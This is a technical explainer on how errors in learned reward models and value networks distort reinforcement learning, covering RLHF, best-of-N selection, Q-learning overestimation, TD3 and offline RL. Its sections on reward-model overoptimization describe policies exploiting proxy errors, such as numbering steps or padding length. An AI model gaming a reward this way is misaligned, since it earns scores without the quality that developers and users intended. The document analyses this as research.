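# Estimation error in learned reward models and value functions

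## Reward models, value functions and the errors in them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a score called a reward, and is trained to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For many tasks nobody can write the score as a formula, and people are too slow and expensive to supply it millions of times, so developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to estimate it. Many set-ups also add a value network, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a partly finished task.

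Both estimates contain error, which matters much more when they are used to guide training than when they are only used to monitor it. Training pushes towards whatever scores highest, and an output can score high because it is good or because the network overrates it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes Goodhart's law, which describes the general pattern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Sometimes the damage is large enough that a simple rule works better than a learned estimate. Examples include the average of a group of attempts, a majority vote, imitation of good examples, and a check of the answer's format.

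### The policy and its reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the general framework, in which an agent interacts with an environment and chooses its actions by a rule called the policy. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A language model fits this framework if each token it writes (a word or a piece of a word) counts as an action. The state is then the prompt and everything written so far. The policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the next token or, by multiplying those probabilities, over whole answers.

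A language model is asked to add up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20, which sum to 63. It writes a few lines of working and then a result. Its attempts vary because it samples tokens at random. Suppose 40% of them end with 63.

The true reward is the quality that training is meant to raise. If only the final number in a math solution matters, a verifier (a program or model that marks an output right or wrong) can compare it with the correct answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. If the working should also be clear and sound, no short program can judge it, and the same is true of essays and advice. Training then uses a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for the true one. Measuring the gap between the two requires knowing the true reward, so researchers often use the scores of a stronger "gold" reward model in its place. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters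 to label pairs of answers, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

### Learning a score from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is trained on comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. For example, a labeller sees two solutions to the multiples-of-3 problem and picks the better one. From many such picks, the reward model learns to assign each solution a number.

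The standard link between picks and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If solutions A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula above from an older theory of noisy choice. In that theory, a person perceives each option's worth with a random disturbance added and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly this formula. The model therefore allows for labellers who contradict themselves, but only if their inconsistency comes from disturbances of this kind.

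Training adjusts the network to make the observed picks as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a chosen answer and a rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen solution scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the chosen solution a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31, and the update would raise the chosen solution's score relative to the rejected one's. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number.

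The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A reward model's output therefore has no natural zero. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better output higher, which doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Two reward models can order every pair identically and still differ in reward variance, which is how widely a model's scores vary across the outputs the policy is likely to produce for a prompt.

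A variant called a process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, and is trained on labels for individual steps. On the multiples-of-3 problem, it would give one score to the line that lists the multiples and another to the line that adds them.

### The value function

A reward model scores a finished answer. A value function gives the expected future reward from a given state under a given policy:

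V(s) = E[reward still to come | current state s].

In the multiples-of-3 problem, the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before the model has written anything, the value is 0.4, because 40% of attempts succeed. Suppose the model then writes "There are six multiples of 3, from 3 to 18." That is correct, and perhaps 80% of attempts succeed from there, so the value is 0.8. If it had written "There are seven" instead, the value might have dropped to 0.05.

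One way to estimate the value of a partial solution is to have the policy finish it ten times, for example, and average the rewards. This Monte Carlo estimate is right on average but takes a lot of compute, because every point in the solution needs its own batch of continuations. Another way is to train a value network (also called a critic), a neural network that predicts the value directly from the text so far. For language models, it is typically another copy of the model with a numerical output at every token, and developers fit it by regression to the rewards that sampled answers eventually received.

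Reward models and value networks look similar, but Lambert distinguishes them by where their targets come from. A reward model usually learns from a fixed set of labels, while the correct output of a value network depends on the policy and so changes during training. If the policy improves until 70% of its attempts reach 63, the value of the blank page is 0.7, and a network that still outputs 0.4 is now wrong even though the problem has not changed.

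### From scores to updates

Training has to turn rewards into changes to the policy's parameters. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy produces answer y, and R(y) for its reward. Expected reward is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all answers. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest, is the sum of R(y)∇p(y). Since ∇p(y) equals p(y)∇log p(y), the whole thing becomes an average over the policy's own answers:

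∇J = E[R(y) ∇log p(y)].

In practice, policy gradient training has the model write some answers, gives each one a reward, and raises the probability of every answer in proportion to its reward.

Applied as written, this update is very noisy. If a reward model scores all solutions between 100 and 101, the update strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled solution, and the randomness of which solutions were sampled hides the small difference between good and bad ones. Subtracting a number b, called a baseline, from the reward reduces this noise. It does not change the expected update as long as b does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and the average of ∇log p(y) is therefore zero. With a baseline of 0.4 on the maths problem, a right answer has a weight of +0.6 and a wrong one −0.4.

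The natural baseline for any state is its value. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. When a language model writes a token, the next state is simply the old text with the token attached, so the advantage is

A = r + V(next state) − V(current state),

where r is any reward paid at that moment. Treat each line of the solution as one action, and "There are six multiples" has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, while "There are seven" has 0.05 − 0.4 = −0.35. With accurate values, training could reward the right line and penalise the wrong one even though the verifier only ever looks at the end.

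### Three ways to get the advantage

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF, trains a value network alongside the policy. It also limits each update, by cutting off the incentive to change a token's probability once that probability has moved a set fraction away from where it was when the model wrote the answer. PPO gets its advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Let δₜ be the one-step difference rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), computed from the value network's outputs. Then, with no discounting of later rewards, which is the usual choice for language models,

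Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first term survives, and the estimate leans entirely on the value network. If the network puts the state after "There are six multiples" at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the line's advantage comes out as 0.2 instead of 0.4. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and leave the reward actually received minus V(sₜ). The value network is then only a baseline, and its mistakes cost variance without pulling the expected update off course. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, accordingly describe λ as a trade between bias and variance.

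Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, gives two reasons: the network is typically about as large as the policy, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a network that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that work, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

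Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF, compares each answer with the average of the others and omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. If one of four attempts reaches the right answer, 63, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Lambert shows that the two methods agree up to a constant factor without the division. The division makes GRPO put extra weight on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

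The group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value before any of the answer is written. If the true success rate is 0.4, the average of 4 answers is typically off by about 0.24 and the average of 64 by about 0.06. The group methods lose detail because they give every token in an answer the same advantage, whatever it contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) notes in comparing GRPO with PPO. If a solution counts the multiples correctly and then makes an addition error, the correct line is penalised as heavily as the error.

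All three methods often add a penalty that keeps the policy π near its starting point πref. The objective becomes expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ πref). The KL divergence is the average of log(π/πref) over the policy's own outputs, and it grows as the policy moves away from πref. Liu and colleagues say the penalty guards against the policy drifting far enough to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Many reasoning set-ups now omit it.

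### Where the errors come from

The most obvious source of error in a reward model is too few comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did barely better than chance, whatever their size, although they caution that the similar threshold for large and small models may be an artefact of their set-up. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference. In the simplest statistical case, where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error in the fitted weights shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

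Labellers also disagree and are sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences in care or expertise, which multiplies the difference between two solutions' scores by the labeller's reliability, β. When the scores are one point apart, a labeller with β = 1 picks the better solution 73% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 picks it only 55% of the time. Differences of taste are harder to handle. If half the labellers like terse solutions and half want every step spelled out, a single score can only be a compromise, and more labels from the same people will not help. Even well-trained annotators make mistakes, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a data set of such annotators' judgements on maths solutions, are incorrect. Labellers may also choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues mention this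 problem, but their experiments leave it out because the gold model defines what counts as right.

Reward models also make errors on outputs unlike anything in their training data. Suppose that in every comparison the labellers saw, the longer solution was the better one. A reward model that equates length with quality fits those data perfectly. If the policy then starts to write solutions far longer than any of them, the score keeps rising even though the quality does not. Training makes this worse because it moves the policy away from the answers used to train the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* tried to keep the reward model current by retraining it on fresh samples from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data.

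The last source of error is limited capacity. A network can be too small to represent what makes an answer good, however many labels it is trained on. Gao and colleagues excluded two reward models of under 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance. Above that size, larger reward models led to better gold scores.

Value networks inherit most of this. They have the moving target on top.

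### Random error, persistent error and bias

In what follows, whether an error recurs when the same solution is evaluated again matters more than where the error came from. Random error is drawn independently at each evaluation. It occurs when a human grader's attention wanders, or when a Monte Carlo estimate uses only a few continuations. If the same solution is evaluated a hundred times, these errors largely cancel and the average is close to the correct value.

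Persistent error recurs whenever the same or a similar item is scored. An ordinary reward model computes a fixed function of the text, so if it scores a muddled solution 1.5 points too high once, it will do so every time. A labeller's random mistake can become persistent error if the network fits it, because the mistake is then encoded in the weights and affects later scores of similar items.

Systematic bias is persistent error in the same direction across a whole class of outputs, such as an extra half point for any answer laid out in numbered steps. It does harm when it favours some answers to a prompt over others. If it raises the scores of all the answers equally, subtracting the baseline removes it.

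The policy gradient treats these very differently. Write the score of answer y as R(y) + e(y) + ε, with e(y) a persistent error that depends on the answer and ε a random one that averages zero for every answer. The random part drops out of the expected update, for much the same reason that a baseline does, and costs only extra samples. The persistent part stays:

∇(expected score) = ∇E[R(y)] + ∇E[e(y)].

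Training a policy to maximize a learned reward pushes it toward the reward model's errors as well as toward what the model scores correctly. If the reward model adds half a point for numbered steps even when they don't improve the response, the policy will learn to number its steps.

Random error cancels like this only where the algorithm averages. Taking the largest of several noisy estimates, as the max operator in Q-learning does, causes overestimation even when the noise has zero mean.

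### What selection does with noise

Selection is easiest to see in best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose each candidate's true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its score is that quality plus independent normal noise, and we keep the highest-scoring of 16 candidates.

With a perfect score, the pick would have an expected quality of 1.77, the average maximum of 16 standard normal draws. With a noisy score, the expected quality is 1.77 times the correlation between score and quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the quality. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71 and the pick's expected quality is 1.25. If the standard deviation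 is 3, the correlation falls to 0.32 and the expected quality to 0.56.

Now add a simple rule that involves no learned model and happens to correlate with quality at 0.6. Its pick is worth 1.06.

| How the pick is made | Correlation with true quality | Ranking accuracy | Expected true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with noise of s.d. 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 1.25 |
| Simple rule | 0.60 | 70% | 1.06 |
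| Score with noise of s.d. 3 | 0.32 | 60% | 0.56 |
| At random | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The simple rule does worse than the good reward model but much better than the poor one. The rule and a reward model perform equally well at a noise level of 1.33. Sampling more candidates is an inefficient way to close the gap. With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the noisier model's pick reaches 1.03, still slightly below what the simple rule gets from 16. The ranking accuracies follow from the same assumptions. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also starts from true reward plus normal noise to relate a reward model's accuracy to the true reward lost by optimising against it.

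The winning score is also inflated. At the higher noise level, the top candidate scores 5.6 on average, ten times its true quality. Whether the noise is random or persistent makes no difference in one round of selection, because each candidate gets a single noise draw either way. The difference appears when candidates are rescored. Averaging four evaluations of each candidate reduces random noise from 3 to 1.5 and raises the true quality of the pick from 0.56 to 0.98, but it leaves persistent noise at 3.

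In all of these cases the noise shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it, because the correlation cannot fall below zero. The pick is therefore never worse than a random one, and more candidates always help a little. Gao and colleagues state the general result that, when quality and noise are normal and independent, the expected true reward at a given score is a fixed fraction of that score, with both measured from their averages. The fraction is the quality's share of the total variance. True reward must then rise whenever the proxy does. In their experiments, true reward rose at first but later fell while the proxy kept rising. This later stage is called overoptimization, and independent normal noise cannot produce it.

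An error that depends on quality does not by itself make optimisation lower the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that if the two are correlated, both are normal, and quality varies more than the error, optimising the proxy still raises the true goal. A large error that is negatively correlated with quality can reverse this. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with quality, the highest-scoring of 16 samples has an average quality of −0.79, clearly worse than a random pick. But optimising such a score lowers quality from the start, whereas the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell.

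That pattern requires a score that is informative over the ordinary range and wrong at the extreme. One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, in which very large values occasionally occur. Another could be a rare kind of output that the reward model badly overrates. Suppose that, with the good scorer from before (noise of 1), one candidate in a thousand is confident nonsense with a true quality of −2 and a score of 10. Among 16 candidates the nonsense hardly ever appears, and the true quality of the selected candidate averages 1.20. With 100 candidates the average is 1.41. With 1,000, the nonsense is present and gets selected 63% of the time, and the average drops to −0.42. Gao and colleagues expect that the decline they measured comes mainly from failures on outputs outside the reward model's training data.

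## Q-learning: how picking the highest estimate produces overestimation

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action in a state. This value, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. An agent with accurate Q-values needs no separate policy network because it can take the action with the highest value in every state.

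The agent learns from transitions. In state s it took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. After each transition it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. If Q(s, a) is 4, the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from 4 to 4.15.

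Q-learning overestimates values because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, much as best-of-N does, and then uses that inflated estimate as a training target for other estimates.

### Why the maximum is too high

Take a state with two actions, both truly worth 0. Each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each is right on average. The larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, which averages to +0.5. In general, if the errors e(a) average zero for every action, then

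E[max (Q(a) + e(a))] ≥ max E[Q(a) + e(a)] = max Q(a).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) reports a bound on the overestimation that Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz derived in 1993. With m actions and independent errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). For ten actions, ε = 1 and no discounting (γ = 1), that is 0.82. The bias is largest when all the actions are equally good. It shrinks when one action is far better than the others, because noise then rarely changes which action has the highest estimate.

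Van Hasselt and colleagues add a lower bound that holds for errors of any kind, including errors that depend on each other. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value V, the errors sum to zero across the actions, and their mean square is C. Then

max Q(a) ≥ V + √(C / (m − 1)).

For m = 10 and C = 1, the highest estimate is at least 1/3 too high. Suppose every error were below 1/3. The errors sum to zero, so at most nine of the ten can be positive, and those would total less than 3. The negative errors would then also total less than 3 in size. The squares of the positive errors would sum to less than 9 × 1/9 = 1, and those of the negative errors to less than 3² = 9, for a total below 10. But the mean square is 1, so the ten squares must sum to exactly 10. The bound is tight because nine errors of +1/3 and one of −3 meet all the conditions.

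The bound falls as the number of actions grows, but it describes the arrangement of errors that produces the least overestimation. Overestimation typically grows with more actions. With independent standard normal errors, the highest of two estimates is 0.56 too high on average, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high.

These errors can arise without any randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated this with ten actions that all had the same true value in any given state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to noise-free samples of that value. Each action's samples had a gap in a different place, so the ten curves had errors in different places, and their maximum was above the true value in almost every state. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but had larger errors between them, and the overestimation got worse.

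An equal overestimate everywhere would be harmless, but in practice some states and actions get more of it than others.

### How the error reaches earlier states

Q-learning trains one estimate towards another, a practice called bootstrapping. An overestimate in one state therefore enters the targets of the states that lead to it.

In a corridor of states that leads to an exit, with no rewards anywhere, every true value is zero. Suppose each state has ten actions, and errors raise its highest estimate by only the minimum of 1/3. The last state's highest estimate is then 0.33. The estimates in the state before it are trained towards 0.33γ, and their own errors add another 0.33 to the highest. With γ = 0.99, the highest estimate reaches 3.2 ten states from the exit and 21 a hundred states from it.

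*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) gives a general formula for how these errors accumulate. A neural network never satisfies its training equation exactly, so each step leaves an error δ, equal to the target minus the estimate. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly shows that the network estimates the discounted sum of r − δ along the path instead of the discounted sum of the rewards r. If δ is −0.1 at each of 100 steps, the first state's estimated value is 10 too high, ignoring discounting.

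Q-learning's overestimation can be large even in a small gridworld. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, the agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid to a goal with a reward of 5. Every other step gives a random reward of −12 or +10, which averages −1. The best route takes four steps after the start, and with γ = 0.95 the starting state is worth about 0.36. Q-learning estimated it at about 14.75 because the random +10 rewards inflated some values and taking the maximum passed them back to the start.

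### Double Q-learning: one estimate chooses, another evaluates

The maximum uses the same numbers to choose an action and to value it, so an action that wins through a lucky error also gets a lucky valuation. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning, from 2010, separates these two jobs. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, QA and QB, and assigns each transition at random to one of them. To update QA, it finds the action that QA rates highest in the next state and looks up that action's value in QB:

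target = r + γ QB(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest QA(s′, a).

When double Q-learning updates QB, the two estimates swap roles. In the example with two worthless actions, an update to QA still selects whichever action QA overestimates, but QB's error on that action is independent of the choice and averages zero, so the bias disappears.

Double Q-learning is still biased when the actions' true values differ. Suppose the true values are 1 and 0, with the same errors of ±1. The plain maximum averages 1.25, which overestimates the true maximum of 1. QA picks the worse action a quarter of the time, and QB correctly values that action at 0 on average, so the double estimate averages 0.75, which is an underestimate.

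Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. DQN already kept an older copy of its weights, called the target network, to stop the targets from shifting at every update. Double DQN differs from DQN only in that the current network chooses the next action and the target network estimates that action's value.

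*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* measured the bias by comparing two figures. The first was the network's highest value estimate, averaged over 125,000 steps of play at regular intervals during training. The second was the discounted reward that the best learned policy actually collected from each state it visited. An unbiased network would have given matching figures. DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games tested, though by very different amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions rose so far that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell just as the predictions began rising sharply. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the rewards it collected, and its training was more stable.

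The table gives game scores on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. "Human starts" means each episode began at a point taken from a human expert's game, so the agent couldn't rely on a memorised sequence of moves.

| 49 Atari games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Standard starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
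| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The tuned version of Double DQN refreshes its target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, among other changes. Right after each refresh the two networks are identical, so Double DQN is briefly the same as ordinary Q-learning.

Scores did not improve in every game. Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, but Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating values. Still, the untuned comparison is fairly strong evidence that overestimation was hurting DQN's performance, because only the target differed and the other settings had been chosen to suit DQN.

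### TD3: the smaller of two critics

A simulated robot chooses joint forces, which are continuous numbers, so it cannot list every action and pick the one with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network (the actor) to output actions to which a value network (the critic) assigns high values. This pushes the actor towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, so the effect is similar to taking a maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for small policy updates. A step that follows the critic raises the critic's estimate at least as much as a step that follows the true values would, and raises the true value by no more. Therefore, if the critic's estimate is at or above the true value for the policy that the true values would have produced, it is also at or above the true value for the policy that the critic actually produced.

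In tests of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking tasks, the critic's estimates were clearly too high. Their average over 10,000 states exceeded the average discounted reward from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The Double DQN remedy barely helped because the actor changes slowly, so the current and target networks were nearly the same. Using two separately trained critics helped more, but they learned from the same stored experience and from each other's outputs, so their errors were not independent.

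Their algorithm, Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), uses the smaller of the two critics' estimates. One round of training runs as follows:

1. Draw stored transitions. For each next state, take the action that a slowly updated copy of the actor would choose and add a little random noise, so that the target doesn't depend on a narrow spike in the critic.
2. Score that action with slowly updated copies of both critics, and set the target to r + γ × the lower score.
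3. Move both critics towards this one target.
4. On every second round, update the actor to raise the first critic's score, and move the copies slightly towards the current networks.

If an action is worth 10 and the two critics estimate 12 and 9.5, the target uses the lower estimate, 9.5. The minimum tends to be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation much less harmful than overestimation. Training moves the actor towards overrated actions, which spreads their error, and away from underrated ones. The minimum also favours states where the critics' estimates vary little, because the expected minimum of two noisy estimates falls as the noise grows.

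The three versions in the next table share TD3's other changes and differ only in how they treat overestimation. Each figure is the average reward per episode after a million steps, over ten trials.

| Task | No correction | Double Q-learning | Smaller of two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,793 | 9,434 | 9,533 |
| Hopper | 1,837 | 1,774 | 3,305 |
| Walker2d | 2,579 | 3,100 | 4,565 |
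| Ant | 850 | 2,446 | 4,185 |

On Ant, a four-legged walker, the minimum made the reward nearly five times as large. On HalfCheetah it made no useful difference.

### Maxmin Q-learning: choosing the amount of bias

TD3 fixes the number of critics at two. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, make the number adjustable. The agent keeps N sets of estimates and, for each action, takes the lowest of the N values. It acts on these lowest values, usually choosing the action for which the value is highest and occasionally a random one. It stores each transition, picks one of the N sets at random, and updates that set on a batch of stored transitions with the target

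r + γ max over a′ of (min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)).

With N = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. A larger N pushes the target down. For m equally good actions and independent errors uniform between −ε and ε, the expected bias is

γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of k / (k + 1/N) for k from 1 to m.

With ten actions, ε = 1 and no discounting, the bias is 0.82 for one set of estimates, 0.46 for two, 0.19 for three, almost exactly zero for four and −0.40 for eight. Splitting the same data among more sets makes each one noisier, which raises ε, but ε only scales the bias and doesn't change the number of sets at which it crosses zero. Real problems rarely have equally good actions and uniform errors, so in practice the number of sets, N, has to be tuned.

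Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each step gave a reward of −1 on average, with random noise added. With little noise, the methods performed about equally. With noise of standard deviation 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps and Double Q-learning still had runs of over 400 steps after many episodes, while Maxmin stayed much more stable. On seven small video games, a neural-network version of Maxmin did as well as or better than the methods it was compared with. In the three games where it clearly finished ahead, it learned more slowly at first.

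### What underestimation costs

Overestimation can help or hurt learning depending on the environment, so pushing every estimate down is not always safest. Lan and colleagues showed this with a small example in which the agent can go right and receive nothing, or go left to a state with eight actions that give random rewards with the same average. If that average is negative, the agent should go right, but overestimation makes it keep going left, and Double Q-learning finds the best policy fastest. If the average is positive, the agent should go left. Q-learning then learns fastest, while Double Q-learning settles on a worse policy because its low estimates lead the agent to go left too rarely to correct them.

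Wagenbach and Sabatelli found a similar problem in blackjack. Double Q-learning undervalued its hands, so the agent tended to stand when it should have drawn another card, and it earned less than versions of Q-learning that slightly overestimated. In their gridworld, the starting state's true value was 0.36. Double Q-learning estimated it at −7.58 and Q-learning at 14.75, so Double Q-learning's error was about half as large and in the opposite direction.

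The size of the bias is a poor guide to the damage. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the best possible value of the starting state was about 181, and a deep Q-network overestimated it by about 1,459. It still performed as well as Double DQN, which underestimated by 132. Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.97 cut the overestimate to about 3.5 without hurting performance. (A lower γ makes the agent more short-sighted, so this remedy won't suit every task.)

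More recently, *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (Omura, Ota and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that uses overestimation early in training and removes it later. Methods like TD3 value the action the current policy would take, so their estimates can improve only after the policy does. A target close to the maximum lets the estimates improve faster, but it overestimates. The proposed method trains the critic with a loss that penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other. When the parameter controlling this asymmetry is near 1, the critic learns something close to the maximum over the policy's actions, and at 0.5 it learns the plain average. The parameter starts near 1 and gradually decreases to 0.5 during training.

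On ten simulated movement tasks with a top score of 1,000, this raised TD3's average from 492.7 to 740.3. For Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions, the average rose from 657.9 to 746.1. When Omura and colleagues held the setting at 0.9 throughout instead of changing it on a schedule, the SAC version scored 588.2, worse than unmodified SAC. They suggest that early overestimates lead the agent to try more actions, whose results then correct the estimates.

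### When the agent cannot test its estimates

An agent that keeps acting can correct its overestimates, because it will try an action it overrates, receive less reward than expected and lower its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect more, so it cannot correct its overestimates this way. Offline learning is still attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

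Suppose the data for some state contain two actions, worth 5 and 6. The network also outputs values for untried actions, and one of these happens to be 9. The Q-learning update uses the maximum, 9, and so passes it back to earlier states. The data contain no transition that would correct it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this persistent error extrapolation error.

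They demonstrated it by training DDPG agents on three sets of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each case another DDPG agent had supplied the data:

- For the first set, that agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the new agent learned from everything it had recorded.
- For the second, the two agents trained side by side on exactly the same transitions. Only the first agent's actions produced new data.
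- For the third, a fully trained agent supplied a million transitions of expert behaviour.

In all three experiments, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied its data. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and the gap appeared in every trial. Only the agent that acted could find out whether its preferred actions worked. The offline agent's value estimates became unstable or diverged from the rewards it obtained. With expert data, the offline agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task.

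*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same pattern on several Atari games. The existing algorithms, trained on data from a single policy, did worse than that policy.

Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this by considering only actions that resemble the data. Their method, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts each proposal within a small range, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to imitation if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. It also puts extra weight on the lower of two value estimates, much as TD3 does.

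BCQ matched or beat the policy that supplied its data in every test. In one test, the data was 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise. Imitation and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly there, while BCQ did much better than the noisy expert. On clean expert data, however, BCQ did worse than behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, which trains a network to predict the action in the data and uses no value estimates.

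### Conservative value estimates

Another way to handle untested actions is to lower their values. A conservative method subtracts a penalty b(s, a) that is large for actions the data rarely contain:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ × (expected highest Q in the next state).

The conservative method estimates rewards and the chances of reaching each next state from the data, then subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value. The penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the action appears in the data. If the penalty is 3/√n, an action tried 100 times with an estimated value of 5 scores 4.7, and an action tried once with an estimated value of 6 scores 3. The conservative method therefore chooses the first action, although plain Q-learning would choose the second.

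*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with a suitable penalty, there is a high probability that every state's estimated value is no higher than the true value of the learned policy. The agent may pass over a good action that has little data, but it doesn't choose an action merely because its value is unknown. The proof covers problems small enough that each state and action can be stored in a table.

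Counting visits is impractical when states are images or joint positions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) gets a similar effect by adding a term to the network's training loss. The term pushes down the values of actions that the network rates highly and pushes up the values of actions in the data. An action that the network rates highly but that isn't in the data is only pushed down.

### When imitation beats learned values

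Behavioural cloning has no value estimates to exaggerate, but it also cannot tell a good recorded action from a bad one. Kumar and colleagues compare the reward each approach can lose relative to the best policy, for tasks in which the total reward is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their upper bounds are

imitation: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

conservative reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

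S is the number of states, H is the effective length of the task, and N is the number of recorded transitions. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behaviour. It is 1 for perfect expert data and grows as the data leave out more of what the best policy would do.

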